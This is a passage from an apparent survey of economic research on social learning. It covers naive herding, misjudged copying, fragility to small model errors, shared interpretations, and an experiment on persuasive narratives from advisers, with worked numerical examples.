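The first signal carries half of the total weight, and the second carries half of what remains. After many people, the belief is roughly 2ᵗ⁻¹ times the sum s₁/2 + s₂/4 + s₃/8 + …, which converges as the line grows. Because the multiplier keeps doubling, everyone ends up certain, and the sign of the sum determines which conclusion they reach. In the example the sum is −1/2, so even an endless run of correct signals cannot outweigh the first wrong one.

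This argument fails if the sum shrinks to zero. The original proof showed only that the sum is never exactly zero at any step, so it could still shrink to zero in the limit. Sánchez Peña (2026), in *E-comment on “Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings”*, showed that this happens with probability zero, because the first signal varies continuously and is independent of the rest.

In Eyster and Rabin's simulations, naive people became certain of the wrong option about 11% of the time. The tenth naive person was at least 95% sure of the wrong option in 11.2% of runs, compared with 0.2% for a rational tenth person. When people learn correctly, the odds they place on the wrong option stay the same on average. Naive people's beliefs drift further in whichever direction they already lean, because each new person counts the same evidence again.

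Oddly, this means that naive people who stay moderately confident for a long time are probably wrong. Suppose a long line of them all put the chance that A is better between 90% and 99%. Double counting would have pushed them past 99% almost at once unless a steady supply of private signals favoured B.

Watching others can also make naive people worse off on average, which never happens to rational people. Suppose each person states a probability and receives a penalty equal to the fourth power of its distance from the truth, which is 0 or 1. Someone who ignored all evidence and always said 50% would receive a penalty of 1/16, or about 0.06. In the long run, the naive people in the simulations have an average penalty of about 0.11, because one time in nine they are certain and wrong. With a squared penalty, their average would still be 0.11, but always saying 50% would give 0.25. Whether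 naive people end up worse off therefore depends on how heavily confident errors are penalized relative to uncertain answers.

More private evidence does not reliably solve the problem. If three naive people take turns forever and each gets a new signal every time, all three may still become certain of the false option, even though any of them could learn the truth by ignoring the other two. Seeing less of the past works better. If each person in the table saw only the action just before her own, the beliefs would run −2, −1, 0, +1, as they should, because nobody could count anything twice.

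People who see all earlier choices sometimes have to count one of them negatively to learn correctly. Suppose Bob and Carol both see Ann's action but not each other's, and Dan then sees all three. Bob's belief is the sum of Ann's signal and his own, and Carol's is the sum of Ann's signal and hers, so Dan has to add their beliefs and subtract Ann's to count every signal once. Eyster and Rabin proved that rational people should imitate only to a limited extent in virtually all settings, and should often imitate in reverse, as Dan does here. Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin (2022) cite this proof but doubt that real people manage such reasoning when they see all their neighbours choose the same restaurant or drug.

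### How much copying people expect

Complete naivety is an extreme case. In Bohren's (2016) *Informational herding with model misspecification*, people know that some earlier choices were copies but misjudge how many. A share p of people are watchers, who see all earlier choices before making their own. The rest are independents, who use only their private signal. The watchers believe that their share is p̂.

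Suppose signals are right 70% of the time, half of the people are watchers, and a herd has formed. All the watchers follow it, as do the independents whose signals agree with it, so 85% of people follow the herd if it is right and 65% if it is wrong. A watcher who knew this could tell which kind of herd she was seeing by counting the dissenters. If she is mistaken about p, her beliefs move, like those of Berk's learner, towards whichever possibility has the smaller KL divergence.

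| Believed share of watchers | Following she expects if the herd is right | Following she expects if it is wrong | What she concludes from a wrong herd (65% follow) | What she concludes from a right herd (85% follow) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 44% | It is right | It is right |
| 50% | 85% | 65% | It is wrong | It is right |
| 80% | 94% | 86% | It is wrong | It is wrong |

In the first row, observers expect too little copying, so they give agreement too much weight. A herd can last forever whether it is right or wrong, and observers may become certain of the truth or of the falsehood. In the last row, they expect so much copying that they give agreement little weight and read too much into ordinary dissent. Every herd breaks up, including the right ones, and observers' beliefs never settle. Between these two cases, observers learn the truth.

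Bohren proves that there are always two such thresholds, one below the true share and one above it. In this example they are about 28% and 69%, so people can misjudge the share considerably without lasting harm. The lower threshold would be zero if fewer than about 29% of people were watchers, because the independents would then supply enough new evidence to make even complete naivety harmless in the long run. Eyster and Rabin's model is the opposite extreme, in which everyone is a watcher and everyone believes that nobody is.

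Whether people learn the truth also depends on how fast the double counting grows. Bohren contrasts naive herding, where the excess weight on early signals doubles with each person, with a model by Guarino and Jehiel, where it grows steadily with time. In that model, the excess grows slowly enough that later evidence eventually outweighs it, so people learn the truth.

The direction of the error affects what a government can do about a false belief. Bohren's example is parents who refuse vaccines after seeing other parents refuse. If parents understood how much of this was copying, the timing of a public information campaign would not affect their eventual beliefs. If they take most refusals as independent judgments, the campaign should start at once, because each further refusal makes the belief harder to change. If they overestimate the copying, no campaign has a permanent effect, so the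 government has to keep campaigning.

The watchers in the first row could discover their mistake, since they see 65% of people following the herd while their model predicts either 76% or 44%. But Bohren assumes they never revise their view of how many people are watchers.

Experiments give some support to the idea that people underestimate how much others copy. Bohren describes one by Ziegelmeyer and colleagues in which experts, who had better evidence than everyone else, chose after a run of identical choices. Experts whose evidence pointed the other way should always have followed it, but they did so 65% of the time after two identical choices and only 15% after five or more. Participants' reported beliefs changed much as they would if every choice had revealed a new private signal.

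Other findings seem to point the other way. Eyster and Rabin discuss Weizsäcker's review of 13 experimental datasets, in which people followed others *less* than they should have. They reply that naivety mainly means giving early signals too much weight relative to later ones, and that people can do this while giving everyone else too little weight relative to themselves. That is a fair answer, but it means that most of these experiments cannot show whether people are naive. In the usual design, with two options and equally strong signals, naive and rational people make the same choices and differ only in their beliefs.

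### When a tiny error is enough

Bohren's watchers can be wrong by 20 percentage points and still learn the truth. *Misinterpreting Others and the Fragility of Social Learning* (Frick, Iijima and Ishii, 2020) describes a population in which an arbitrarily small error about one another's tastes can prevent people from learning it.

In the model, each person starts with one private signal about, say, the quality of a new product. In every round, she meets somebody at random and sees whether that person is buying it. Whether people buy depends on their tastes as well as their beliefs about quality, and using the product does not reveal its quality, as with a food whose long-term health effects are unknown. If everyone knows how tastes vary in the population, everyone eventually learns the quality.

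For example, let quality lie between −1 and 1, and suppose a person buys if the quality plus her taste is more than zero. Tastes are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but everyone thinks the standard deviation is 0.9. Suppose the quality is 0.5 and people have correctly worked this out. They expect 71.1% of people to buy, but only 69.1% do. They would expect 69.1% if the quality were 0.45, so they lower their estimates. Fewer people then buy, which makes the quality look lower still. This continues until the estimate reaches 0, where half of the population buys however widely tastes vary, so people see what they expect. If the quality is negative, the estimate rises to 0 in the same way. Everyone becomes certain that the quality is exactly 0, whatever it really is.

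More generally, let F(θ) be the true share of people with tastes below θ, and let F̂(θ) be the share that everyone believes in. Except at the ends of the range, people can become certain of a given quality only if

F̂(θ) = F(θ)

where θ is the taste of someone who would be indifferent about buying at that quality. The true quality does not appear anywhere in this condition. It affected only the initial private signals, which lose their influence as people see more and more choices. Frick and colleagues say that learning has become *decoupled* from the truth.

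They prove that for any distribution of tastes and any quality, an arbitrarily small error can make everyone certain of that quality. Most errors have less extreme effects. With well-behaved distributions, any error divides the range of true qualities into a finite number of intervals, and people reach the same conclusion for every quality within an interval. The bias depends on the kind of error. Underestimating how much tastes vary leads to conclusions that are too moderate, as in the example, while underestimating the number of fake enthusiasts makes people far too optimistic.

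A lone observer who made the same mistake would end up only slightly wrong. If he watches buyers who all know that the quality is 0.5, he sees 69.1% of them buy and infers a quality of 0.45. He keeps that estimate because it does not affect what they do. The overconfident manager's conclusions did affect her data, but each result still depended on her teammate's true ability. Her error about his ability was five times her overconfidence, so a tiny amount of overconfidence would have led to only a small error. A small flaw can matter more to a lone learner when two explanations fit equally well, as they did for Jin's worker. Jin finds that in such cases an arbitrarily small flaw in the model can change which explanation the learner adopts.

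The slide towards a false belief can be extremely slow, because people keep using everything they have seen, including the early rounds. In the example, the estimate falls roughly in proportion to t^(−0.1), where t is the number of rounds, so halving it takes about a thousand times as many rounds as have already passed. If people were wrong about the standard deviation by 1% instead of 10%, halving the estimate would take about 10³⁰ times as many. So although the final belief does not depend on the size of the error, a population with a very small error could stay close to the truth for any practical length of time.

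Small errors do less harm when people consider only a few possible qualities. Suppose everyone knows that the quality must be −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. If they believe it is 0.5, they expect 71.1% to buy. The 69.1% who actually buy is much closer to that than to the 50% they would expect at 0, so they do not change their minds. With any finite list of possible qualities, small enough errors are harmless, but the tolerable error shrinks to zero as the list gets longer. Frick and colleagues suggest that a central bank or a consumer protection agency might therefore do better to release only vague information.

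### What keeps learning tied to the truth

Economists have also proved that learning is robust to small errors. Frick and colleagues report that in a general model by Bohren and Hauser (2021), people learn the truth whenever their error is small enough. The model covers several kinds of mistake about other people, including naive herding. The two results are compatible because Bohren and Hauser make an assumption that rules out decoupling.

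Bohren's earlier model shows how such an assumption works. However long a herd lasts, the independents keep acting on their own signals, so the number of dissenters always depends on which option is really better. The watchers' room for error about the population shrinks as independents become rarer. When half of the people are watchers, the watchers learn the truth if they estimate that share at between 28% and 69%. When 90% are watchers, the range is 85% to 94%, and when 99% are, it is 98.5% to 99.4%. The margin hardly changes relative to the number of independents, which watchers can overestimate by a little under a half or underestimate by a little over a third. But when there are almost no independents, even a tiny error in the estimated share of watchers can put the number of independents outside that margin.

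The fragility in Frick and colleagues' model does not depend on random meetings. People who choose one after another can be just as vulnerable without the assumption that prevents decoupling. According to Arieli and colleagues, a 2023 paper by Frick, Iijima and Ishii shows that arbitrarily small errors can cause extreme failures in this setting too. The fragility depends on whether fresh evidence continues to show up in people's choices. Each new person in the line brings a new private signal, but once people are nearly certain, almost none of them act on their signals.

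### The benefits of thinking a little less of others

Arieli and colleagues study people who choose in turn when strong private signals are possible but rare, and everyone misjudges how rare they are for others. They work out exactly how sensitive learning is to this mistake. They measure rarity by a number α, where the chance of a signal strong enough to leave one option with a probability below q is roughly proportional to q^α when q is small. A higher α therefore means that strong signals are rarer. People know the α for their own signals but believe that it is α̃ for everyone else's. If α̃ is higher than α, they underrate other people's evidence, which Arieli and colleagues call condescension.

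Suppose n people in a row have made the same choice. The next person then thinks that the chance they are wrong is about n^(−1/α̃), and she breaks the herd only if her own signal is strong enough to outweigh that. The chance of such a signal is roughly n^(−α/α̃) if the herd is wrong and n^(−(α+1)/α̃) if it is right. Whether somebody is bound to break the herd sooner or later depends on whether these chances, added up over all n, come to infinity. They do if the power of n in the denominator is 1 or less. If it is more than 1, the herd may last for ever. With a true α of 2, the possibilities are:

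| Believed α̃ | Chance that the next person breaks a wrong herd | Chance that the next person breaks a right herd | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (overrates others) | 1/n^1.33 | 1/n² | A wrong herd may last for ever |
| 2 (correct) | 1/n | 1/n^1.5 | Everyone is eventually right, but the expected number of mistakes is infinite |
| 2.5 (mildly condescending) | 1/n^0.8 | 1/n^1.2 | Everyone is eventually right, and the expected number of mistakes is finite |
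| 3.5 (very condescending) | 1/n^0.57 | 1/n^0.86 | No herd lasts, right or wrong |

When people have correct beliefs about others, a wrong herd eventually breaks because the sum of 1/n is infinite, but the sum grows so slowly that the herd can last an extremely long time. A wrong herd can become permanent if people overrate others even slightly. If they slightly underrate others, wrong herds break much sooner and right ones still last. This holds for any α, as long as α̃ exceeds α by less than 1.

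The condescending person does worse than she would with correct beliefs because she pays too little attention to what others have done, but this also makes her choice reveal more of her private evidence, which helps everyone after her. In Banerjee's herd externality, by contrast, people hurt those after them by following others and so revealing less of their own evidence.

Arieli and colleagues establish whether the expected number of mistakes is finite, but not how large it is, so their results do not show how much a real group would gain. They also assume that everyone has the same degree of condescension, and their method does not cover normally distributed signals, for which strong evidence is rarer than any value of α allows.

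### Choices that never appear

In the models so far, people see every earlier choice or a fair sample of them. Websites, however, often show purchases more readily than decisions not to buy. Zhao (2026), in *Social Learning with Selective Sampling*, shows that people can still learn the truth if they know how the site selects what it displays. Suppose it shows a random 90% of purchases and 30% of refusals, and a customer sees 45 purchases and 15 refusals. She can divide each number by its display rate and conclude that about 50 people bought and 50 did not. Even if the site never shows refusals, a customer who knows how many people came before her can work out how many refused.

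A small mistake about the display rate can mislead customers. Suppose the site shows a customer each earlier purchase with 99% probability and never shows refusals, but customers think it shows all purchases. Sometimes the latest purchase is missing from a customer's screen, and she mistakes the gap for a refusal. She assumes the previous customer saw the whole history, so she infers that the evidence up to that point, as a whole, did not favour buying. If her own signal is also unfavourable, she refuses.

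If the product is good and 30% of private signals are unfavourable, this happens to at least 0.3% of customers, however many have come before. If customers had known the true display rate, the share making the wrong choice would have fallen to zero. Zhao proves that this kind of failure can occur even when the error about the display rate is arbitrarily small.

This failure is much milder than naive herding or the slide in beliefs about product quality. The proof shows only that mistakes never die out, and the minimum rate of 0.3% would be lower if the error were smaller. The actual rate could be higher, since other purchases may also be missing from the screen. Zhao also does not rule out that, for any particular display rule, small enough errors would be harmless. A customer who knew that the site leaves out one purchase in a hundred would see a gap after a long run of purchases and conclude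 that the site had probably failed to show one.

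## Sharing interpretations compared with sharing only beliefs or choices

Naive herders and the observers in Bohren's model draw wrong conclusions because they have to guess why other people chose as they did. Asking those people might help, but people who explain a choice often pass on an interpretation along with their evidence, or instead of it. That interpretation can change how a listener understands evidence she already has.

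### How discussion brings people back to where they started

Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2022), in *Shared Models in Networks, Organizations, and Groups*, study people who have the same prior and see the same data, so they can exchange only interpretations. Everyone knows a default model, and each person also thinks of one explanation of her own. People then hear one another's explanations and adopt the one that makes the data most probable (the fit rule).

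Their main example is an election, seen by right-leaning voters who think that both candidates are equally likely to win but that a left-leaning victory would probably be unfair:

| | Wins unfairly | Wins fairly |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning candidate | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| Right-leaning candidate | 12.5% | 37.5% |

The left-leaning candidate wins the count, and officials find no evidence of fraud. Under the true model, which is also the default, this happens exactly when that candidate wins fairly, so a voter who keeps the default is certain that the election was fair. But she had given a fair left-leaning victory a probability of only 12.5%, so the default has a fit of 0.125.

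Other voters suspect that officials sometimes miss fraud, or that the system is rigged so that officials never report fraud when the left wins. The table gives the fit of each story, using an assumed rate at which officials miss fraud.

| Story | Chance that officials report no fraud after an unfair left-leaning win | Fit | Belief that the election was fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default (true) | 0 | 0.125 | 100% |
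| Officials miss a third of frauds | 1/3 | 0.25 | 50% |
| The system is rigged | 1 | 0.5 | 25% |

The belief that the election was fair halves each time the fit doubles. No story can have a fit above 0.5, because nobody can dispute who won the count. Once people have talked enough, they all adopt the story that the election was rigged, which leaves them 25% confident that it was fair. They would have given the same figure beforehand for any left-leaning victory, so the officials' report has no effect, even though it should have settled the matter. If the right-leaning candidate had won, the same voters would have ended up 75% confident that the election was fair, again matching their prior.

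Schwartzstein and Sunderam say that discussion *hardens* a person's reaction when it gives her a better-fitting explanation, and *mutes* it when it moves her belief back towards her prior. The two are connected, because the limit that fit places on a lone persuader applies here too. If the *movement* of a belief is the largest factor by which it raises the probability of any state, then

best possible fit of a story that supports a belief = 1 / movement

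The default raises the probability of a fair left-leaning victory from 12.5% to 100%, a factor of 8, and has a fit of 1/8. The rigged story raises no probability by more than a factor of 2, and has a fit of 1/2. As people hear more interpretations, they switch to better-fitting ones, which allow beliefs to change less. If people will consider any interpretation and everyone hears everyone else, they all end up with their prior beliefs and an interpretation under which the data were certain to occur.

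Most people talk mainly to those who reacted as they did. Suppose people initially think there is a 50% chance that a left-leaning government would be better for the country. An event then makes some of them at least 75% sure that it would be, and they discuss the event only with one another. They settle on exactly 75%, the belief in their group that is closest to the prior. The story behind that belief has a fit of 2/3, while a story that leads to a belief of 90% has a fit of at most 0.56. Someone whose first reaction was 90% therefore becomes less extreme but more confident that she understands what happened.

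Agreement on one question can also lead to agreement on another. In a version of this example, people think that a left-leaning government does better in crises that call for scientific expertise, and they initially put the chance that the country is in such a crisis at 50%. After each group discusses the same data, the left-leaning group puts the chance at 62.5% and the right-leaning group puts it at 37.5%, although neither group formed around that question.

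Contact between groups may not reduce such differences much, because outsiders usually share only one or two of their arguments. Suppose someone is initially certain that the left would govern better because of a story with a fit of 0.5. An opponent's story with a fit of 0.6 would change her mind if she heard it before talking to her own group. If she has already talked to her group, she has a story with a fit of 0.67 and rejects the opponent's. She knows that other people disagree and has heard one of their reasons, so her beliefs do not depend on an echo chamber that hides opposing views.

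By the same logic, an organiser who wants a group to act should gather many arguments for acting, since one of them may fit the evidence better than any single speaker's. The organiser should also exclude moderates who say that the event changes nothing. They are the greatest threat because their interpretation can fit the evidence perfectly. A manager who cares more about unity than about any particular decision should let everyone speak, and can expect the status quo to prevail.

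Muting depends on people having enough explanations to choose from. In another of the paper's examples, half of a set of past startups succeeded, and investors consider only a few kinds of explanation: all startups had the same chance of success, success depended on whether profits or the managers' experience passed some threshold, or each result was due to something unique to that startup. The optimists, who talk only to one another, settle on the explanation that startups fail when their managers are inexperienced. It fits about seven times as well as their other candidate and leaves them more optimistic than before. Schwartzstein and Sunderam report that in simulations of this example, discussion still tends to mute reactions on average.

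Schwartzstein and Sunderam also look for this pattern on StockTwits, a social network for investors, using about 1.8 million messages posted around 40,000 earnings announcements. Normally, 94% to 95% of messages from users who were usually optimistic about a company were optimistic. That share fell below 85% after bad news and returned to normal within two days. Pessimists reacted to good news in much the same way. Schwartzstein and Sunderam acknowledge that the data cannot show whether discussion caused the recovery, since people may have found new explanations by themselves. The recovery could also have occurred because users who had changed their minds sold their shares, lost interest and stopped posting.

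They argue that a preference for comforting beliefs would not produce this delay, because people would dismiss bad news at once. This is a reasonable objection to the simplest version of the hope rule, but people may need a day or two, and some help from others, to find a comforting story.

In *Discussion of "Sharing Models to Interpret Data"*, a commentary on a later version of the paper, Ederer (2024) asks whether social learning in this theory makes matters strictly worse, since people who hear more models react less to the data and so may never learn the truth. Social learning does make matters worse when the data are as informative as the officials' report. But if the data are uninformative, people are right to return to their priors, and discussion helps those who had overreacted. Schwartzstein and Sunderam give the example of a manager who holds an open meeting to correct staff who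 have read too much into an event. Ederer also objects that it is unrealistic for each person to hear and evaluate thousands of interpretations. In a small group, nobody may think of the story that explains everything.

### Adopting someone's interpretation without adopting their conclusion

Stories in the election example spread because they fit the data. Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides (2026), in *Contagious Misinterpretations*, study interpretations that spread because influential people hold them, whether or not they fit the data. Each person has a belief about which hypothesis is true and also a *reading* of each hypothesis, which is the probabilities it gives to the possible observations. People share beliefs through one network and readings through another. The networks can differ because someone may accept a commentator's reading of the hypotheses but reject the commentator's belief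 about which one is true.

Let ℓᵢ(s | θ) be the probability that person i expects of observation s if hypothesis θ is true, and let μᵢ(θ) be her belief in θ. In each period, she does three things:

1. She averages other people's readings: new ℓᵢ(s | θ) ∝ ∏ⱼ ℓⱼ(s | θ)^bᵢⱼ
2. She averages other people's beliefs: interim μᵢ(θ) ∝ ∏ⱼ μⱼ(θ)^aᵢⱼ
3. She sees a new observation s and applies Bayes' rule: new μᵢ(θ) ∝ ℓᵢ(s | θ) · interim μᵢ(θ)

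The sign ∝ means she rescales the results to add up to 1. The weights bᵢⱼ and aᵢⱼ measure how much she relies on person j's readings and beliefs, where j can be herself. These are geometric averages, equivalent to ordinary averages of log odds.

The first step uses no data, so its outcome depends only on people's initial readings and whom they listen to. If everyone can influence everyone else, directly or indirectly, all readings converge to a geometric average of the initial ones, weighted by each person's long-run influence. From then on, the group learns like a single person with a misspecified model. It becomes certain of the hypothesis that, under this shared reading, has the smallest KL divergence from the data, with each person's data weighted by her influence over beliefs.

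In the paper's running example, two communities are deciding whether a vaccine works. In both, 70% of people are vaccinated, so vaccinated people would account for 70% of severe cases if the vaccine were useless and a smaller share if it worked. Community 1 expects an effective vaccine to lower that share moderately, while Community 2 expects an effective vaccine to prevent almost all severe cases among vaccinated people.

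| | Share of severe cases expected among the vaccinated if the vaccine works | Share expected if it does not | Share observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community 1 | 30% | 70% | 70% |
| Community 2 | 5% | 80% | 30% |
| Shared reading | 6% | 79% | |

The shared reading is close to Community 2's because that community has 90% of the influence over readings. It also has 62.5% of the influence over beliefs. On its own, Community 1 would conclude that the vaccine does not work, and Community 2 would conclude that it does. The next table shows how far an average observation moves the log odds for or against the vaccine when the communities share only beliefs and when they also share readings.

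| What they share | Effect of Community 1's data | Effect of Community 2's data | Total, weighted by influence over beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs only | 0.34 against | 0.26 for | 0.03 for |
| Beliefs and readings | 1.34 against | 0.28 for | 0.33 against |

If the communities share only beliefs, both become certain that the vaccine works. If they also share interpretations, both become certain that it does not, about ten times as fast. The difference comes almost entirely from how Community 1 interprets its own data. A severe case in a vaccinated person counts against the vaccine by 7 to 3 under its original interpretation and by about 13 to 1 under the shared one. Community 2 has more influence in both networks, but by spreading its demanding standard it leads both communities to the opposite of its own conclusion.

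More hospital data of the same kind would not change this conclusion. Under the shared reading, the group accepts the vaccine only if at least 63% of severe cases, weighted by influence, are among the unvaccinated. The actual figure is 55%. The conclusion would reverse only if Community 2's influence over beliefs rose above 83% or its influence over readings fell from 90% to below about 29%.

In this example the vaccine works in one community and not in the other, so the reversal is not necessarily a mistake. Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides then examine cases with a single true answer to find out when sharing interpretations does harm.

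### When a shared reading helps and when it hurts

If everyone starts with an accurate interpretation of the true hypothesis, sharing interpretations cannot help. The group will learn the truth from shared beliefs alone, as long as for every false hypothesis at least one person can use their interpretations to tell it apart from the truth. Sharing interpretations can do harm, however, because one interpretation cannot match several different sets of data.

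Suppose the vaccine works in both communities, but better in one. Half of the severe cases in Community 1 are among vaccinated people, so the vaccine prevents about 57% of severe disease there. In Community 2, 5% of severe cases are among vaccinated people, so it prevents about 98%. Each community expects exactly what it sees. Now suppose Community 2 has 90% of the influence over interpretations and Community 1 has 90% of the influence over beliefs. The communities come to share an interpretation close to Community 2's, under which moderate protection looks more like failure than success. Both become certain that the vaccine does not work, although each had interpreted its own data correctly before they talked.

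This cannot happen if everyone sees the same kind of data, because accurate readings of the true hypothesis are identical and averaging them changes nothing. Sharing readings is therefore safe unless people's readings of some false hypothesis also average out to match the data, which is unlikely.

If some people misread their own data, sharing can lead the group to either the right conclusion or the wrong one. Suppose 40% of severe cases in both communities are among vaccinated people, so the vaccine prevents about 71% of severe disease. Community 1, with its original moderate reading, correctly concludes that the vaccine works. Community 2 counts each vaccinated case as 16 to 1 evidence against the vaccine and each unvaccinated case as only about 5 to 1 in favour, so it concludes that the vaccine doesn't work. Both readings are logically acceptable, since both communities expect an effective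 vaccine to leave fewer than 70% of cases among the vaccinated.

If Community 2 has 90% of the influence over beliefs and Community 1 has 90% of the influence over readings, sharing only beliefs leads everyone to the wrong answer, while sharing readings leads everyone to the right one. The results reverse if the communities swap influence. Because the communities have the same data, their influence over beliefs makes no difference once they share readings, and the answer depends only on whose reading prevails. Whether the answer is right or wrong, the group ends up unanimous and certain, so its agreement is not evidence that the shared reading was a good one.

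The theory's most restrictive assumption is that readings never change in response to data. Community 2 would still expect an effective vaccine to leave 5% of cases among the vaccinated, even after years of seeing 40%. Under the fit rule, it would have adopted Community 1's accurate reading once it compared the two. After only 20 severe cases, eight of them in vaccinated people, Community 1's reading makes the record more than a thousand times as probable as Community 2's does. Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides acknowledge that people might correct some misreadings if they checked them, and describe letting readings respond to data as the natural next step.

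The theory compares sharing interpretations with sharing beliefs, but not with observing choices. A choice between two options reveals less than a stated belief, because it shows which option a person favored but not how strong her evidence is. Groups that see only choices can therefore stop learning much sooner, and the theory does not show whether sharing interpretations would make them better or worse off.

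### The restaurant queue with a story added

The following illustration, which is not a published result, compares sharing interpretations with sharing only choices. It adds a story to the queue from the cascade example, where restaurants A and B are equally likely to be better and each private signal is right 70% of the time. When people in that queue share only their choices, they eventually pick the better restaurant 84.5% of the time.

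Ann's signal favours A, so she chooses A. Bob sees this and is 70% confident in A before he considers his own signal, which favours B. Under the true model, the chance of a contrary signal at this point is

0.7 · 0.3 + 0.3 · 0.7 = 0.42

Ann then tells him that he would have seen this signal whichever restaurant was better, perhaps because every good restaurant gets a few bad reviews. Under her story, his signal had a probability of 1 in either case, so by the fit rule he prefers her story to the truth. He disregards his signal, still believes with 70% confidence that A is better, and chooses A. If everyone behind him hears the same story about any contrary signal, the whole queue copies Ann and is right 70% of the time.

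Carol, who is third, may not know that Bob heard a story. If she assumes that both earlier choices each reveal a signal, she is 84.5% confident in A before looking at her own signal. That confidence would be justified in an ordinary cascade, but here it is 14.5 percentage points too high. She would copy too, even without hearing a story, because her own signal could not outweigh two others. Telling one story to Bob is therefore enough to reduce the whole queue's accuracy to 70%, if the people behind him don't know about it. If they knew, and heard no such story themselves, they would ignore his choice. Carol would then act as the second person in the queue, and the queue's accuracy would return to 84.5%.

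Bob loses nothing by copying Ann, because their signals cancel out and each restaurant is equally likely to be better. All the harm falls on the people behind him, who no longer learn what he knew. The size of the harm therefore depends on what indifferent people would do without the story. If they tossed a coin, as in the original model by Bikhchandani and colleagues, the queue would be right only about 75% of the time. If they always copied, it would be right 70% of the time, and the story would make no difference.

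The story does more damage if Bob has better evidence. Suppose his signal is right 99% of the time, so he should be about 98% confident in B. The story still fits his contrary signal better than the true model does, giving it a probability of 1 rather than about 30%. If he accepts the story, he disregards nearly conclusive evidence. Rare, very strong signals normally correct a wrong herd, but this story would prevent that too. In practice, people would probably refuse to explain away evidence that strong, so the story is most dangerous when the evidence against the herd is ambiguous.

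Onlookers can also learn much more from people's choices when false stories make people ignore one another than when they make people ignore their own evidence. Suppose someone tells Bob instead that Ann would have chosen A either way, perhaps because it is closer to her home. He then ignores her choice and follows his own signal. If everyone heard this about everyone else, each person would be right only 70% of the time, but each choice would reveal that person's signal. An onlooker who knew this and went with the majority of 25 choices would be right about 98% of the time.

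### Honest reasons

People in the queue can reach the same 98% if they honestly report their signals as their reasons. After 25 reports, anyone can count the signals on each side and choose the option that most of them support. Even when someone copies an earlier choice, her evidence isn't lost, because she has reported it.

Partial reports are less effective. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that people who discuss their reasons often leave out some that they heard from others. In one version of the queue they cite, each person sees all the earlier choices but only the previous person's signal, and wrong cascades can still last forever. If signals are right 70% of the time and indifferent people follow their own, this queue ends up right about 91% of the time.

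Suppose Ann and Bob both chose A. Carol copies them whatever her signal, but she tells Dan what it was. If her signal and his both favour B, they cancel out Ann's and Bob's, so Dan follows his own signal and chooses B, and the next person is in the same position Ann was. If Dan chooses A, people infer that at least one of Carol's and Dan's signals favoured A. This makes A look good enough that no later pair of signals favouring B can outweigh it, so everyone after Dan chooses A.

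Wrong cascades also remain possible if conversation has any cost, however small. Bikhchandani and colleagues consider people who can pay to learn a predecessor's full belief, which may include what she learned from those before her. At some point, copying the predecessor's choice becomes better for the next person than paying to learn her belief, and people stop asking.

| What people learn from those before them | How often the queue ends up right | Average confidence of an onlooker |
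|---|---|---|
| Choices | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| Choices and the previous person's signal | 91% | 91% |
| Honest reports of 25 signals | 98% | 98% |
| Choices and the story that a contrary signal would appear either way | 70% | 84.5% if the onlooker takes the choices as ordinary |

In the first three rows, onlookers understand what people in the queue could see, so their confidence matches their accuracy, however good or bad the information is. In the last row, onlookers misunderstand how people chose, and this alone makes them overconfident.

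### Why an extra message can hurt a group but not a careful reader

A reader who understands how a message came about cannot do worse, on average, for having read it. She could always ignore it and choose as she would have done anyway, so she will let it change her choice only when that improves her chances. In symbols, if m is the message and a is her choice,

Σ P(m) · max P(a is right | m) ≥ max P(a is right)

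where the sum runs over the possible messages and each maximum is over her choices. A particular message may still mislead her, as an honest signal does three times in ten, but the gains from other messages at least make up for it.

This protects Bob only if he knows when Ann would tell her story. If she says "You would see that either way" to everyone with a contrary signal, whichever restaurant is better, the remark contains no information and he should give his signal its usual weight. If she says it only after checking his source and finding it worthless, he should believe her, which will make him more accurate. A reader who judges the story only by fit treats these two cases alike, because she lets the message change what her other evidence means without asking whether the message would have been the same if the truth were different.

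A message can harm people later in a chain even when everyone understands it perfectly, just as a slightly better signal for Ann can. Bikhchandani and colleagues make this point about public disclosures. Suppose a critic whose recommendations are right 71% of the time publishes one before anybody chooses. Everyone follows it, so they are all right 71% of the time. Ann and Bob do slightly better than the 70% they would have managed without the critic. But Carol would otherwise have been right about 78% of the time, and people far back in the queue 84.5% of the time.

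Each of them is still right to follow the recommendation. By the time they choose, the evidence they could have learned from others is already missing, and ignoring the critic would only lower their accuracy to 70%. People far back in the queue would be better off only if the critic were right more than 84.5% of the time. Alternatively, if people reported their own signals as well as choosing, the recommendation would be one more signal in the pool and could no longer hide the others.

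## What experiments show about how people choose and spread stories

*Narrative Persuasion* (Barron and Fries, 2024) turns Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory into a game between a financial adviser and an investor to test whether real listeners judge a story only by how well it fits the data or also consider why they are being told it.

### Advisers who explain a company's past

An investor and an adviser both see whether an invented company succeeded or failed in each of ten years. They know that it changed its chief executive once, after year 2 and before year 9, and that its chance of success was constant under each chief executive. The investor estimates the chance of success under the current chief executive, and does better the closer his estimate is to the true value. The adviser sends him three numbers: the year of the change, the chance of success before it and the chance after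 it. The investor has to estimate only the last of these, and the other two serve to explain the company's record.

Some advisers gain if the investor ends up optimistic, some if he ends up pessimistic, and some if his beliefs are accurate. The investor does not know which kind of adviser he has. In one condition, the adviser knows the true process. In the other, she has seen only the same ten years of data as the investor, and he knows this.

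In an example from the paper, the true chance of success was 66% up to year 6 and 50% afterwards. An adviser who wants the investor to be optimistic says that the change came after year 3 and that the chance rose from 33% to 72%. Suppose the company succeeded in one of the first three years, all of the next three and two of the last four. The fit of each story is then:

| Story | Change after year | Chance before | Chance after | Probability of the record |
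|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 6 | 66% | 50% | 0.14% |
| Exaggerated forecast only | 6 | 66% | 72% | 0.09% |
| Adviser's full story | 3 | 33% | 72% | 0.22% |

If the adviser only exaggerates the forecast, her story fits the data worse than the truth does. If she also gives an earlier date for when the current chief executive took over, crediting him or her with three good years from the previous one's tenure, her story fits about 1.6 times as well as the truth.

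Real advisers did much the same, biasing the forecast in their own favour and adjusting the other two numbers to compensate for the worse fit. Investors who met an optimistic adviser became more optimistic than those who met a pessimistic one, even when they knew that the adviser had no information they lacked. A strategic listener would have ignored such an adviser, who could offer only an interpretation that suited her.

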